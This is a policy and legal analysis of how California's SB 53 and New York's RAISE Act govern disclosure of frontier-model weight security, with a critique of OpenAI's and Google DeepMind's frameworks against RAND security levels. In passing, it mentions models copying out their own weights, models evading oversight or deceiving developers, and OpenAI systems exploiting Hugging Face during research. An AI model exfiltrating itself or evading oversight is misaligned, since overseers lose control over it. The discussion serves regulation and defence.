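The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, and an approach can be very general. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". It calls the security item a summary of the safeguards "in place", so the staff expected developers to describe their present defenses, but only in summary. The lack of standards is hard to reconcile with the law's findings, which call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", because two companies can both comply with descriptions that nobody could compare.

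The phrase "cybersecurity practices" covers what a company does, whether or not it works. It is unclear how far the phrase extends beyond computers. RAND's categories of attack include physical entry and bribing staff, but a developer could argue that guards and background checks are not cybersecurity and leave them out. The first version of New York's law avoided this doubt by listing administrative, technical and physical protections.

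"Modification or transfer" covers sabotage as well as theft. The clause is therefore broader than RAND's scale, and a developer that published only a RAND level would address theft but not sabotage. "Transfer" presumably includes copying, since that is usually how weights would be stolen. It does not clearly include breaking into the company's servers and running the model there, or training an imitation on the model's answers. SB 53 mentions unauthorized access to weights in its definition of an incident, but not in this clause.

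"Internal or external parties" is the most demanding phrase. It requires a framework to cover insiders as well as outside hackers, whereas RAND's SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model. The developer must also cover a cloud provider's technician, whether or not the technician counts as an insider. It is less clear that the phrase covers a model that copies out its own weights, since a "party" is normally a person or an organization. The tenth subject on the list partly fills this gap by including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight.

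### Two meanings of "unreleased"

SB 53 defines "model weight" and "deploy" but not "unreleased". The word could mean that the developer has not published the weights, or that it has not deployed the model. The difference matters for most commercial models, which companies deploy without publishing the weights.

If "unreleased" means never made public, the clause covers every model whose weights the company keeps private, including models it already sells access to. It excludes only models whose weights anyone can download. Theft isn't a concern for those weights, but someone could still tamper with the developer's own copy.

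If "unreleased" means not yet deployed, the clause stops covering a model's weights on the day the company starts selling access to the model. The developer could then say nothing about how it secures the weights behind its main products. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so the clause would also stop covering a model offered to only a few chosen customers. Sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment.

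The text gives some support to each meaning. A developer that deploys a model must publish the model's "release date", which suggests that the drafters thought of release and deployment as the same event. But "unreleased" describes the weights, not the model, and the drafters did not use their defined term "deploy" here. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally to carry out its purposes, and the Assembly staff's paraphrase of the clause omits the word "unreleased". The broader meaning seems more likely to be right, since a stolen model is as dangerous after launch as before. But a company that wanted to disclose little would have a respectable argument for the narrower one.

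Only a court or the Legislature can settle the matter, because SB 53 gives no agency the power to write rules on what a framework must contain. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, but only for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The choice of meaning makes no difference to the theft of Agent-2's weights in *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain keeps the model for itself and the weights are unreleased in both senses.

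### What a developer can leave out

A developer might write that it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and employees through encryption, limits on access and monitoring. It is hard to say which word of California's clause that sentence would fail to satisfy. Yet it leaves out four things a reader would need:

- the attacker, since "outsiders" could be teenagers or a foreign intelligence service
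- a security level, on RAND's scale or any other
- a test of the defenses by anyone, inside or outside the company
- the result of such a test

The sentence lists controls, but too vaguely for a reader to compare them with a RAND benchmark. The clause addresses one of the five questions for a published framework, the one about controls. It partly addresses the one about present and future, because "practices" suggests things the company already does.

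Other subjects on the list come a little closer to requiring detail. The developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, and how it uses third parties to assess whether its mitigations of catastrophic risk are effective. A company that counts weight security among those mitigations would have to say something about outside testing. But here too the duty is to describe an approach, and a statement that the company uses outside testers where appropriate might be enough.

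Developers disclose results mainly in the transparency report they publish when they deploy a model. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If a model is never deployed, the developer doesn't have to publish this report, but it sends summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. According to the Assembly staff, the September 2025 amendments removed the assessments of internal use from the bill's public disclosures. Even the confidential summaries concern the risks of using a model, so a developer could reasonably think they don't need to cover theft.

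### What makes the description binding

The description is binding mainly because a developer must comply with its own framework. A company that writes that no more than 50 people can copy its weights has broken the law if the true number is 80, but if it writes only that it limits access appropriately, hardly any number would put it in breach. The law therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to remove the details that would let a reader judge the company's security level.

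A company can also change a commitment instead of breaking it. SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. The new version can be weaker, and the public might not learn of the lower standard until a month after the company adopted it. Readers who kept the old text could compare the two.

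Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have carried out and complied with their frameworks. In September 2025, the Legislature added an exception for statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable under the circumstances. The exception would probably protect a company that claimed SL3 after a favorable outside review and then lost its weights to a criminal gang. A company that claimed SL3 despite having a review that put it at SL2 would have trouble showing that the claim was reasonable.

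Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. In a joint letter that Assembly staff reproduced, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called the fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements.

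The Attorney General is unlikely to discover a false description of weight security without help from inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who report violations if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably covers many security engineers. The September amendments removed contractors from this protection. Outside auditors and red-teamers (people hired to test a system by attacking it) are the people most likely to have measured a company's defenses, but the Assembly committee's staff pointed out that the change leaves them with no protection under the bill.

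### Redaction

A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as the reason for secrecy allows, it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 does not give officials a specific right to see that text, although the Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

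These grounds for redaction apply most naturally to the weight security part of a framework, but the redaction has to be necessary. A developer might easily justify hiding its network layout, but would find it harder to justify hiding the class of attacker it prepares for. Whether such details would help an attacker is disputed.

The trade groups objected that justifying redactions is less effective than not having to disclose the sensitive material at all. The law already gives them most of what they wanted, because the developer decides how much detail to write down. A company that publishes one general sentence has nothing to redact and therefore nothing to justify. Readers would learn more from a heavily redacted page, since it would show that the company had specific practices and had documented them.

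### When stolen weights count as an incident

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services. Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

The Legislature added this restriction late. In 2024 it passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required independent audits and cybersecurity safeguards before a developer trained a frontier model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and commissioned a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. Earlier versions of SB 53 still included independent audits from 2030. Amendments printed in early September 2025 dropped the audits and, according to Assembly staff, narrowed some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". The staff did not name the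 categories, but the theft of weights was presumably one of them.

The act's whistleblower section also supports this. It has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which also covers the theft of weights if it results in "damage to, or loss of, property". The property wording may be left over from a wider draft. It has little practical effect, because the definition helps determine which employees the act protects and does not require anyone to report a theft.

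The staff analysis lists AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, among the bill's supporters. Staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the amendments, so the listing does not show that AI Futures Project approved of the narrower definition. Anthropic also supported the bill, writing that the expert group had endorsed "trust but verify" and that SB 53 put this principle into practice through disclosure. That description fits the bill with audits better than the bill without them, at least for weight security, because outsiders cannot check a company's account of its weight security by using its products.

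### Who must be told about a silent theft

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies an unreleased model over several weeks. The developer's security team finds evidence of the theft a month later. The thieves have not yet used the model, and nobody has been hurt.

The company does not have to report the theft to the Office of Emergency Services. The provision on weights covers only incidents that result in death or injury, and this theft has caused neither. The theft does not fit the other three kinds of incident either. Two of them, loss of control over a model and a catastrophic risk that materializes, also require actual harm, and the third concerns a model that deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event in which a model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious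 crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Human spies stealing the weights does not meet that definition, however valuable the weights are. A fall in the company's share price would not count as damage, since SB 53 excludes losses of equity value.

The law also requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This emergency rule does not help here because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

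A company whose weights have left its control does not have to tell the public. If it changes its security practices enough to alter its framework materially, it has to publish the new version with a justification, parts of which it could redact. Falsely announcing that its weights had never left its control might break the ban on misleading statements, but staying silent would not, because silence is not a statement.

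SB 53 would not have required OpenBrain's leaders to tell the White House about the theft in *AI 2027*. A security engineer could report such a theft to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but SB 53 does not require them to. The act would protect the engineer if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company had violated it or that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public. Other laws or a government contract might require the company to notify someone, and SB 53 leaves those duties in place.

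If the thieves later used the model in an attack that killed someone, the theft could become reportable. The developer would have 15 days to report after discovering the incident, which in practice means after connecting the death to its stolen model. A government that used the copy only to speed up its own AI research, as both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* warn could happen, might never cause an injury that anyone could trace to the theft.

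### New York's first version and its replacement

New York began with a stricter law. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. The signed text (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025) required a large developer to write, publish and implement a "safety and security protocol" before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" to appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorized access or misuse, "including by sophisticated actors", leading to critical harm.

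That wording had three features that California's lacks. The word "reasonable" gave courts a standard for judging the protections themselves. The phrase "sophisticated actors" referred, though vaguely, to capable attackers. The duty also covered all frontier models within the developer's control, whether or not the developer had released them.

The definition of an incident was wider too. The theft of weights counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or an AI acting autonomously. The developer in the example above might have argued that a government with its own weapons laboratories gained little from the model. But if the model was dangerous enough for the theft to count, the developer would have had 72 hours to tell New York's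 attorney general and homeland security division.

Hochul signed the act on the condition that lawmakers amend it, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a comparison of the two states' laws by the law firm Cooley. The amendment appeared in January 2026, and she signed it on March 27. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the earlier provisions with a close copy of California's law.

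| | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer describes | How it "approaches" cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights | "Reasonable" protections for all frontier models in its control | "In detail", how it "handles" cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights |
| When it must report stolen weights | If death or bodily injury results | If the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | If death or bodily injury results |
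| Deadline for the report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Officials' right to see redacted text | None stated | On request, except where federal law requires redaction | None stated |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Cooley also lists an annual independent audit among the provisions that the amendment removed. The audit requirement appears in an earlier print of the bill on the New York State Senate's website but not in the version that Hochul signed, so New York, like California, dropped it before the bill became law.

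The replacement differs from California's clause by requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, another law firm's summary, says that the two states mandate identical frameworks. A one-sentence description might pass in California but would be hard to defend as detailed in New York. The act does not say what the details must cover, so a long account of encryption could satisfy it without naming an attacker or a security level. Since a company will probably publish a single framework for both states, Californian readers should benefit from whatever New York enforces.

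New York, like California, now does not count a theft of model weights that injures nobody as a critical safety incident, so such a theft does not trigger the reporting deadline. New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, and starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

### Whether New York's new office can demand more

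The amended act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) that can write rules to implement the act, a power that no Californian agency has. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that they would promote safety and transparency. The act's non-exhaustive examples are information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and the transmission of frameworks to the office.

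The office could probably use this power to say what "in detail" means for weight security. A rule requiring frameworks to name the attackers a developer prepares for, or to state a security level and the date of the last outside test, would be a publication requirement of the kind the act describes. A rule requiring developers to reach SL3 would be much harder to justify, because the act is about disclosure. Only the legislature can change the definition of a critical safety incident. The office might require a separate report on any theft of weights, though a developer could object that this gets around the limit lawmakers chose.

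The office might also be able to ask about security through the disclosure statement that large developers must file with it at least every two years, which must contain "all the information required by the office". The act itself lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer would surely argue that the statement is meant to identify companies and should not cover their defenses.

The act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal risk from the state's public-records law, but not frameworks or new kinds of report. To collect more sensitive detail in those documents without helping thieves, the office would have to rely on other exemptions.

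DFS has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its AI oversight office is new and small. Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). She said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". That would go well beyond publication, and it suggests that the governor, at least, thinks the state might demand more than the current disclosures.

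### Enforcement and federal preemption

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must register by that date through a portal the DFS office opened on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. The DFS office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in one, but it cannot impose the act's main penalties. The attorney general has to sue over an inadequate framework or a broken commitment. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

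California's first official reports are due on the day New York's law takes effect. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. The silent theft in the example would not appear in the incident total, so a total of zero would not rule out weight theft.

Federal law could displace both statutes. The National Law Review notes that President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation a few days before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act. By March 2026, the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. Cooley advised that spring that both laws would remain in force until Congress or the courts acted. New York opened its portal and set up an enforcement unit in November, which suggests that neither had acted by then.

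SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a defense contract like OpenBrain's in *AI 2027* required a real company to keep its security measures secret, the company could lawfully leave them out of the framework it publishes in California. New York's act has no exception for federal contracts, but it allows redactions for national security.

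## OpenAI's framework: a list of controls

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, states that it is the company's frontier AI framework under California's law. Two of its 20 pages cover security. They list many measures that also appear in RAND's benchmarks, but they don't name any outside attacker or security level. A company at almost any level from SL2 upward could publish the same two pages.

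The document also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the European code of practice. A separate, older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets out how OpenAI manages the most serious risks from its models. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older one remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Security practices that appear only in the *Preparedness Framework* are probably not binding under SB 53 in the way that those in the newer document are.

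The security chapter describes a program to protect model weights, training data and customer data, then lists measures in a four-row table that OpenAI calls "non-exhaustive". The first row's heading repeats the statute's phrase "unreleased model weights", but the text beside it omits "unreleased", so the word's two possible meanings make little difference, at least for that row.

### What the four rows cover

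The first row, on the weights themselves, begins with encryption at rest and in transit. Encryption at rest makes the file useless to someone who steals a disk, and encryption in transit makes it useless to someone who taps a network cable. Neither protects a model in use, since a computer has to decrypt the weights to run them. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* acknowledges that thieves who compromise the systems that run a model are liable to get its weights. Experts also told RAND that a few people, for example in operations or legal departments, may have emergency access to all the relevant encryption keys.

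Multi-factor authentication requires staff to give a second proof of identity, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. Its strength depends on the type of second proof. In 2024, RAND cited a criminal service that could get around multi-factor authentication for $400 a month, which is within the budget of the weakest class of attacker RAND considered. Physical security keys resist such attacks much better, but OpenAI's table doesn't mention them.

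The same row lists multi-party approval, which stops a dishonest employee, or a thief with one stolen account, from acting alone. It works only if the step the thief needs requires approval, and OpenAI does not specify whether reading the weights, copying them or granting someone else access does. Detailed logs help investigators after a theft, and continuous monitoring could stop one in progress. But RAND warns that an attacker with many zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) can defeat the monitoring software too. Physical access controls and inspections protect the buildings that house the servers.

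The second row covers staff who use the weights through a program without handling the file. OpenAI limits this access to authorized people, regularly reviews the controls on it, and caps the rate of use. It doesn't state the cap, which could delay a thief by days or by decades depending on how low it is. The row also says that the granting of access "may be monitored and logged", which doesn't commit OpenAI to doing either.

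Under insider threats, OpenAI lists screening and regular training for employees and contractors, along with monitoring for unusual activity. It does not mention the staff of cloud providers. It also runs models in sandboxes (confined computing environments) and restricts outgoing connections by default. These measures would hinder an employee who tried to send the weights out, or a model that tried to send out its own.

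The last row, security assurance, covers checks on the controls in all the other rows: simulated attacks, penetration tests, automated scans for known flaws, and outside audits. OpenAI also invites outsiders to report vulnerabilities and keeps an incident team on call around the clock.

### Matching the list to RAND's benchmarks

For each measure, the table below gives the lowest RAND benchmark that contains it or something close to it. The matches are approximate because OpenAI describes most measures in only a few words.

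| Measure OpenAI lists | Lowest RAND benchmark | What a reader would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored weights | SL1 | Who holds the keys, and where |
| Multi-factor authentication | SL1 | Whether staff use physical security keys, as at SL2 |
| Logging of access | SL1 | Whether the logs cover every sensitive action, as at SL2 |
| Encryption in transit | SL2 | Whether it covers every transfer of weights |
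| Physical access controls | SL2 | Whether they cover every site that holds weights |
| Regular security training | SL2 | Little that would change the level |
| Outside penetration tests | SL2 | What access the testers had, and what they found |
| Vulnerability reporting and constant incident response | SL2 | The size and skill of the team |
| Multi-party approval | SL3, for changes to sensitive code | Which actions need approval |
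| Rate-limited interface to the weights | SL3 | The limit per person and in total |
| Staff screening | SL3 | How thorough it is, and whether it is repeated |
| Monitoring of staff for unusual activity | SL3, as part of an insider-threat program | Whether it covers everyone who can reach the weights |
| Sandboxes and restricted outgoing connections | SL3 | How many exceptions exist |

Five of the 13 entries have their first close match at SL3, and all five help against insiders, whom RAND leaves out of its threat model at SL2. This is modest evidence that OpenAI's defenses go beyond SL2 in places. But most of what defines the SL3 benchmark is quantitative, so a company where 1,000 people had direct access to the weights, 20 times RAND's suggested limit, could publish the same list.

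The list doesn't show that OpenAI meets SL2 either. At that level, RAND considers it critical to gather all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, keep weights off laptops, and put encryption keys in a dedicated management system. OpenAI doesn't say in its chapter whether it does any of these. A company of its size very probably does all of them, but a reader would be relying on its reputation.

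None of the entries requires SL4. OpenAI mentions no confidential computing, no physically separate installation for the weights and no hardware limit on outgoing data. OpenAI could still be at SL4, because the list is not exhaustive and a company at SL4 would also have everything in the table. The list is therefore compatible with anything from an incomplete SL2 to SL5.

### What the audits test

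OpenAI names two kinds of outside check, ISO 27001 certification and a SOC 2 Type II audit. Under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, a company identifies its own risks, decides which to reduce and which to accept, and chooses controls accordingly. An outside certifier then checks that the company follows this process. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm examines whether the controls a company describes were suitably designed and worked throughout a set period, largely by inspecting samples of records. OpenAI says its latest SOC 2 report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy from July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026.

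These audits have some value because an auditor may well notice that former employees still have accounts or that nobody reviewed access for six months. Such gaps in ordinary practice are RAND's main concern at SL2. However, neither audit specifies an attacker the company must be able to stop. RAND's SL1 and SL2 benchmarks refer to US government standards on software development and network access, but not to ISO 27001 or SOC 2.

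Confirming that managers approved each access request does not simulate the year-long, 100-person operation that RAND expects from a leading state. States can also use software flaws that neither the company nor its auditor knows about, so a company can pass every audit while running software with such a flaw. RAND cites a count of about 30 of these flaws, called zero-days, that investigators have caught attackers using each year since 2014, which is a minimum. It also notes that Chinese law requires people who find such flaws to tell the government before they tell the software's maker.

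It is also unclear how much the audits cover the systems that matter most for weight security. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) defines their scope product by product, and OpenAI describes the SOC 2 examination as covering its API and its business versions of ChatGPT. A research cluster training an unreleased model is not a product, so a clean report on ChatGPT Enterprise might not cover the security of the weights there. The public can't check, because only customers with an account on OpenAI's trust portal can read the SOC 2 report.

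### Answers to the five questions

**Attackers.** OpenAI does not say who it expects to steal its weights, apart from a row on insiders. The *Preparedness Framework* refers only to "external and internal adversaries". Other OpenAI documents do mention states. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) warned of increasingly sophisticated state-backed hacking. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, lists lone individuals, non-state groups and state programs among those who might misuse a model to make biological weapons. It has no such list for those who might steal the model.

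**Level.** OpenAI doesn't state a security level for its model weights, either on RAND's scale or on one of its own. It sorts models into three numbered tiers by how much they could help with cyberattacks, but it doesn't assign a degree of weight protection to each tier. The *Preparedness Framework* comes closer by listing security practices that OpenAI requires for any model of "High" capability, such as hardware-backed security for critical resources and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. The April 2025 version has no equivalent list for the higher "Critical" threshold. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold, which it did in cybersecurity.

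**Controls.** OpenAI answers this question best, though without a single quantity that would let a reader compare its controls with a benchmark.

**Evidence.** OpenAI names types of tests but does not say who tested its weight security or what the results were. In the *Preparedness Framework*, it committed to publishing a summary of key metrics from its security audits. The Astra system card's passage on security controls mentions dedicated measures against weight exfiltration and an insider-risk program, but contains no metrics. The same card gives much more detail about the model's abilities. For instance, it reports that the security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 hacking challenges and that the model solved 86.

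OpenAI describes its controls in the present tense, as existing practices. This wording reveals little about whether the controls are fully in place or still goals, as events later in the summer showed. On August 7, the company announced that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company was introducing "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" and pausing any work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, added that a significant number of workloads were still paused. The company was also reducing permanent access rights and improving its collection of security logs.

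Part of this work followed an incident in which OpenAI systems other than Astra exploited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Immediately afterward, OpenAI paused research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. In May it had written that it ran models in sandboxes, with outgoing connections restricted by default. That may have been true, since a default allows exceptions, but readers could not have told from it how much work would fall short of the standard OpenAI set in August. The May wording fits the company's security equally well before and after the changes, so OpenAI could argue that changes like these do not require it to publish an updated framework.

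### Why a company might choose this form

The most obvious reason is security. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of the Astra system card as a public summary of an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold network diagrams or alarm thresholds, but a weaker one to withhold the class of attacker, because a foreign intelligence service, for example, already knows which class it belongs to.

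A company also has legal reasons to be vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own published safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). Those commitments had become enforceable under SB 53 a month earlier. This was only an allegation, and it came before OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but it shows how closely outsiders will compare a company's promises with its conduct. Stating a RAND level would be riskier than listing controls, because OpenAI might have to defend even a sincere claim of SL3 in court.

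General wording also lets a security team replace a weak control with a better one without first rewriting a public document. This flexibility helps when models improve as fast as Astra did, but OpenAI could keep most of it by publishing a level and a date and describing the individual controls in general terms.

OpenAI could also have written down the sensitive details and redacted them, as SB 53 allows, but its published version marks no redactions. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fuller text exists.

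OpenAI says its framework is designed to meet laws including those of California and the European Union, but it does not name New York's. If the company relies on the same two pages to comply with the RAISE Act once that law takes effect, New York's attorney general will have to decide whether a list of examples without numbers counts as a description "in detail".

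## Google's framework: security levels tied to model capabilities

Unlike OpenAI, Google gives security levels on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1 of April 17, describes five dangerous capabilities a model might develop and recommends a security level for each, ranging from slightly above SL2 to SL4. However, these are recommendations to the whole industry, with broad exceptions, and Google does not say in the framework which level protects any of its own models.

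### How capability levels lead to security levels

Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause or contribute to severe harm if nobody took precautions. Google tests its models for these abilities. It also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, as a warning that a model may cross the critical level before the next full assessment.

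Once a model reaches a critical level, Google considers both safeguards on how people use the model and security for its weights. For the misuse levels, the safeguards on use only have to be adequate by the time Google offers the model to outsiders. The security condition also applies to further development, which makes sense because someone could steal the model before its release.

| Critical capability level | What the model can do | Recommended security level | Google's main reason for not going higher |
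|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be as capable at theft as RAND's OC3 |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe additional harm | 2+ | Automated defenses and social adaptation could limit the harm, and stronger security would slow innovation |
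| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Machine learning R&D acceleration 1 | Has already sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | 3 | The speed-up would come from models combined with workflows, so the weights alone matter less |
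| Machine learning R&D automation 1 | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | 4 | None; Google accepts that the costs to innovation may be substantial |

These reasons are useful because they are specific enough to dispute. The first, for example, holds only if the thief is also the eventual user. A criminal group that stole a model could sell it to people who could never have broken into Google, or post it online for them to download. Google acknowledges in the same entry that a leak could be highly damaging.

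Version 3.1 also introduces "tracked capability levels", lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and another covers models skilled enough at evading oversight to potentially undermine human control. Google recommends no numbered security level for either.

### What Security Level 2+ adds

Until April 2026, Google recommended RAND's SL2 for the misuse capability levels. SL2 does not cover insider threats, so Security Level 2+ keeps it as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors".

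Google's examples of these measures are dedicated insider-risk teams, background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access, checks of training data for tampering, sandboxes for untrusted inputs, simulations of attacks by well-resourced adversaries, and an active search for intruders with responders available around the clock. RAND already expects round-the-clock response at SL2, but it doesn't expect insider-threat programs and background checks until SL3, so 2+ goes further than SL2.

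The difference between 2+ and SL3 is less clear, because both are meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals. In a footnote, Google DeepMind explains that it takes only the goals and principles of each level from RAND, not the benchmark controls. By that rule, 2+ ought to be SL3. Yet Google separates the two by their controls, writing that SL3 may add measures to prevent any one person from getting access alone, harden infrastructure and prevent data from leaving.

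A reader can reasonably infer that at 2+ a single employee might still be able to reach the weights, and that the barriers to copying them out might be weaker. If so, insider theft is harder at 2+ but not likely to fail, and Google is right not to call it SL3. But Google gives no probability of stopping either kind of attacker, so 2+ could be almost anywhere between the two RAND levels.

Google's statement that the simulated adversaries may include "Advanced Persistent Threat" groups adds to the confusion, because security specialists use that term mostly for hackers working for states. Practicing against these groups' methods is worthwhile, but it does not make 2+ a level that stops state hackers, and Google does not describe it as one.

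### From version 1.0 to version 3.1

The first version of the framework, in May 2024, used Google's own security scale, from 0 to 4. Level 1 was roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3, so level 0, where Google DeepMind then placed itself, was presumably below SL3. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) announced version 2.0, which recommended a security level for each critical capability level. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that do advanced AI research, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

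Google announced version 3.1 in a short note added to that post. The note covers the tracked levels but not the move from SL2 to 2+, which was the new version's most important change for weight security. That move appears in the list of changes at the end of the framework.

### Is this Google's framework under SB 53?

Unlike OpenAI, Google does not identify its document as its framework under California's law. In version 3.1, SB 53 appears only in a footnote, as part of the web address for Anthropic's compliance framework.

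Even so, version 3.1 is very probably Google's SB 53 framework. As of July 2026, Google DeepMind's page about frontier safety listed only versions 1.0 to 3.1, with no separate compliance document. In a review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organization GovAI tentatively welcomed the apparent absence of a second document. The contents also fit the law. Google promises a review at least once a year, as SB 53 requires, and has added a section on internal governance, which the law also addresses. Like the statute, the framework covers unauthorized modification of weights as well as theft.

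With only one document, readers have no second account of weight security to compare it with. But Google should say plainly which text it regards as its legal framework, because it has to comply with that text.

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights in general, but Google assigns security levels only to models that have crossed a critical capability level. For other models, it refers to its common security infrastructure and its Secure AI Framework, a general approach whose six elements include strong foundations, automated defenses, and detection and response. Google calls the resulting protections "state-of-the-art", a description that readers cannot match to a security level.

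### How much a recommended level commits Google to

Google defines a recommended security level as its view of the minimum "the field of frontier AI should apply" to models with a given ability, which makes it advice to the industry. The closest Google comes to a promise is in its rules for deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable.

Under those rules, Google can continue developing or deploying a model that has crossed a critical level if its weights have the recommended security. It can also continue if it "otherwise" judges the security adequate, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Google can judge security adequate if, for example, it matches or exceeds the protection of other models with similar capabilities or risks. So if a rival protected a comparable model at SL2, Google could leave its own at SL2 and still follow its framework.

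An exception makes sense when anyone can download an equally capable model, because securing another copy then protects nobody. But Google's exception also applies when a competitor has such a model and guards it poorly, even though a thief would still have to steal it.

The GovAI reviewer's statement that Google "commits to a higher security standard for misuse risks" in version 3.1 seems too generous. If the document is Google's SB 53 framework, missing the recommended security level would not be enough to break it. Google would probably have to go ahead without making any of the permitted judgments, or make one that it could not honestly defend.

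### Does any level cover theft by a state?

Of the levels Google recommends, only SL4 is meant to stop state operations, and then only most of the standard ones. Stopping top-priority operations requires SL5, which Google does not recommend for any model. The weights of a model that could fully automate AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation, and Google itself writes that unrestricted access to such a model could be catastrophic.

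In Google's defense, no company can yet achieve SL5, but Google could still have named it as an eventual goal.

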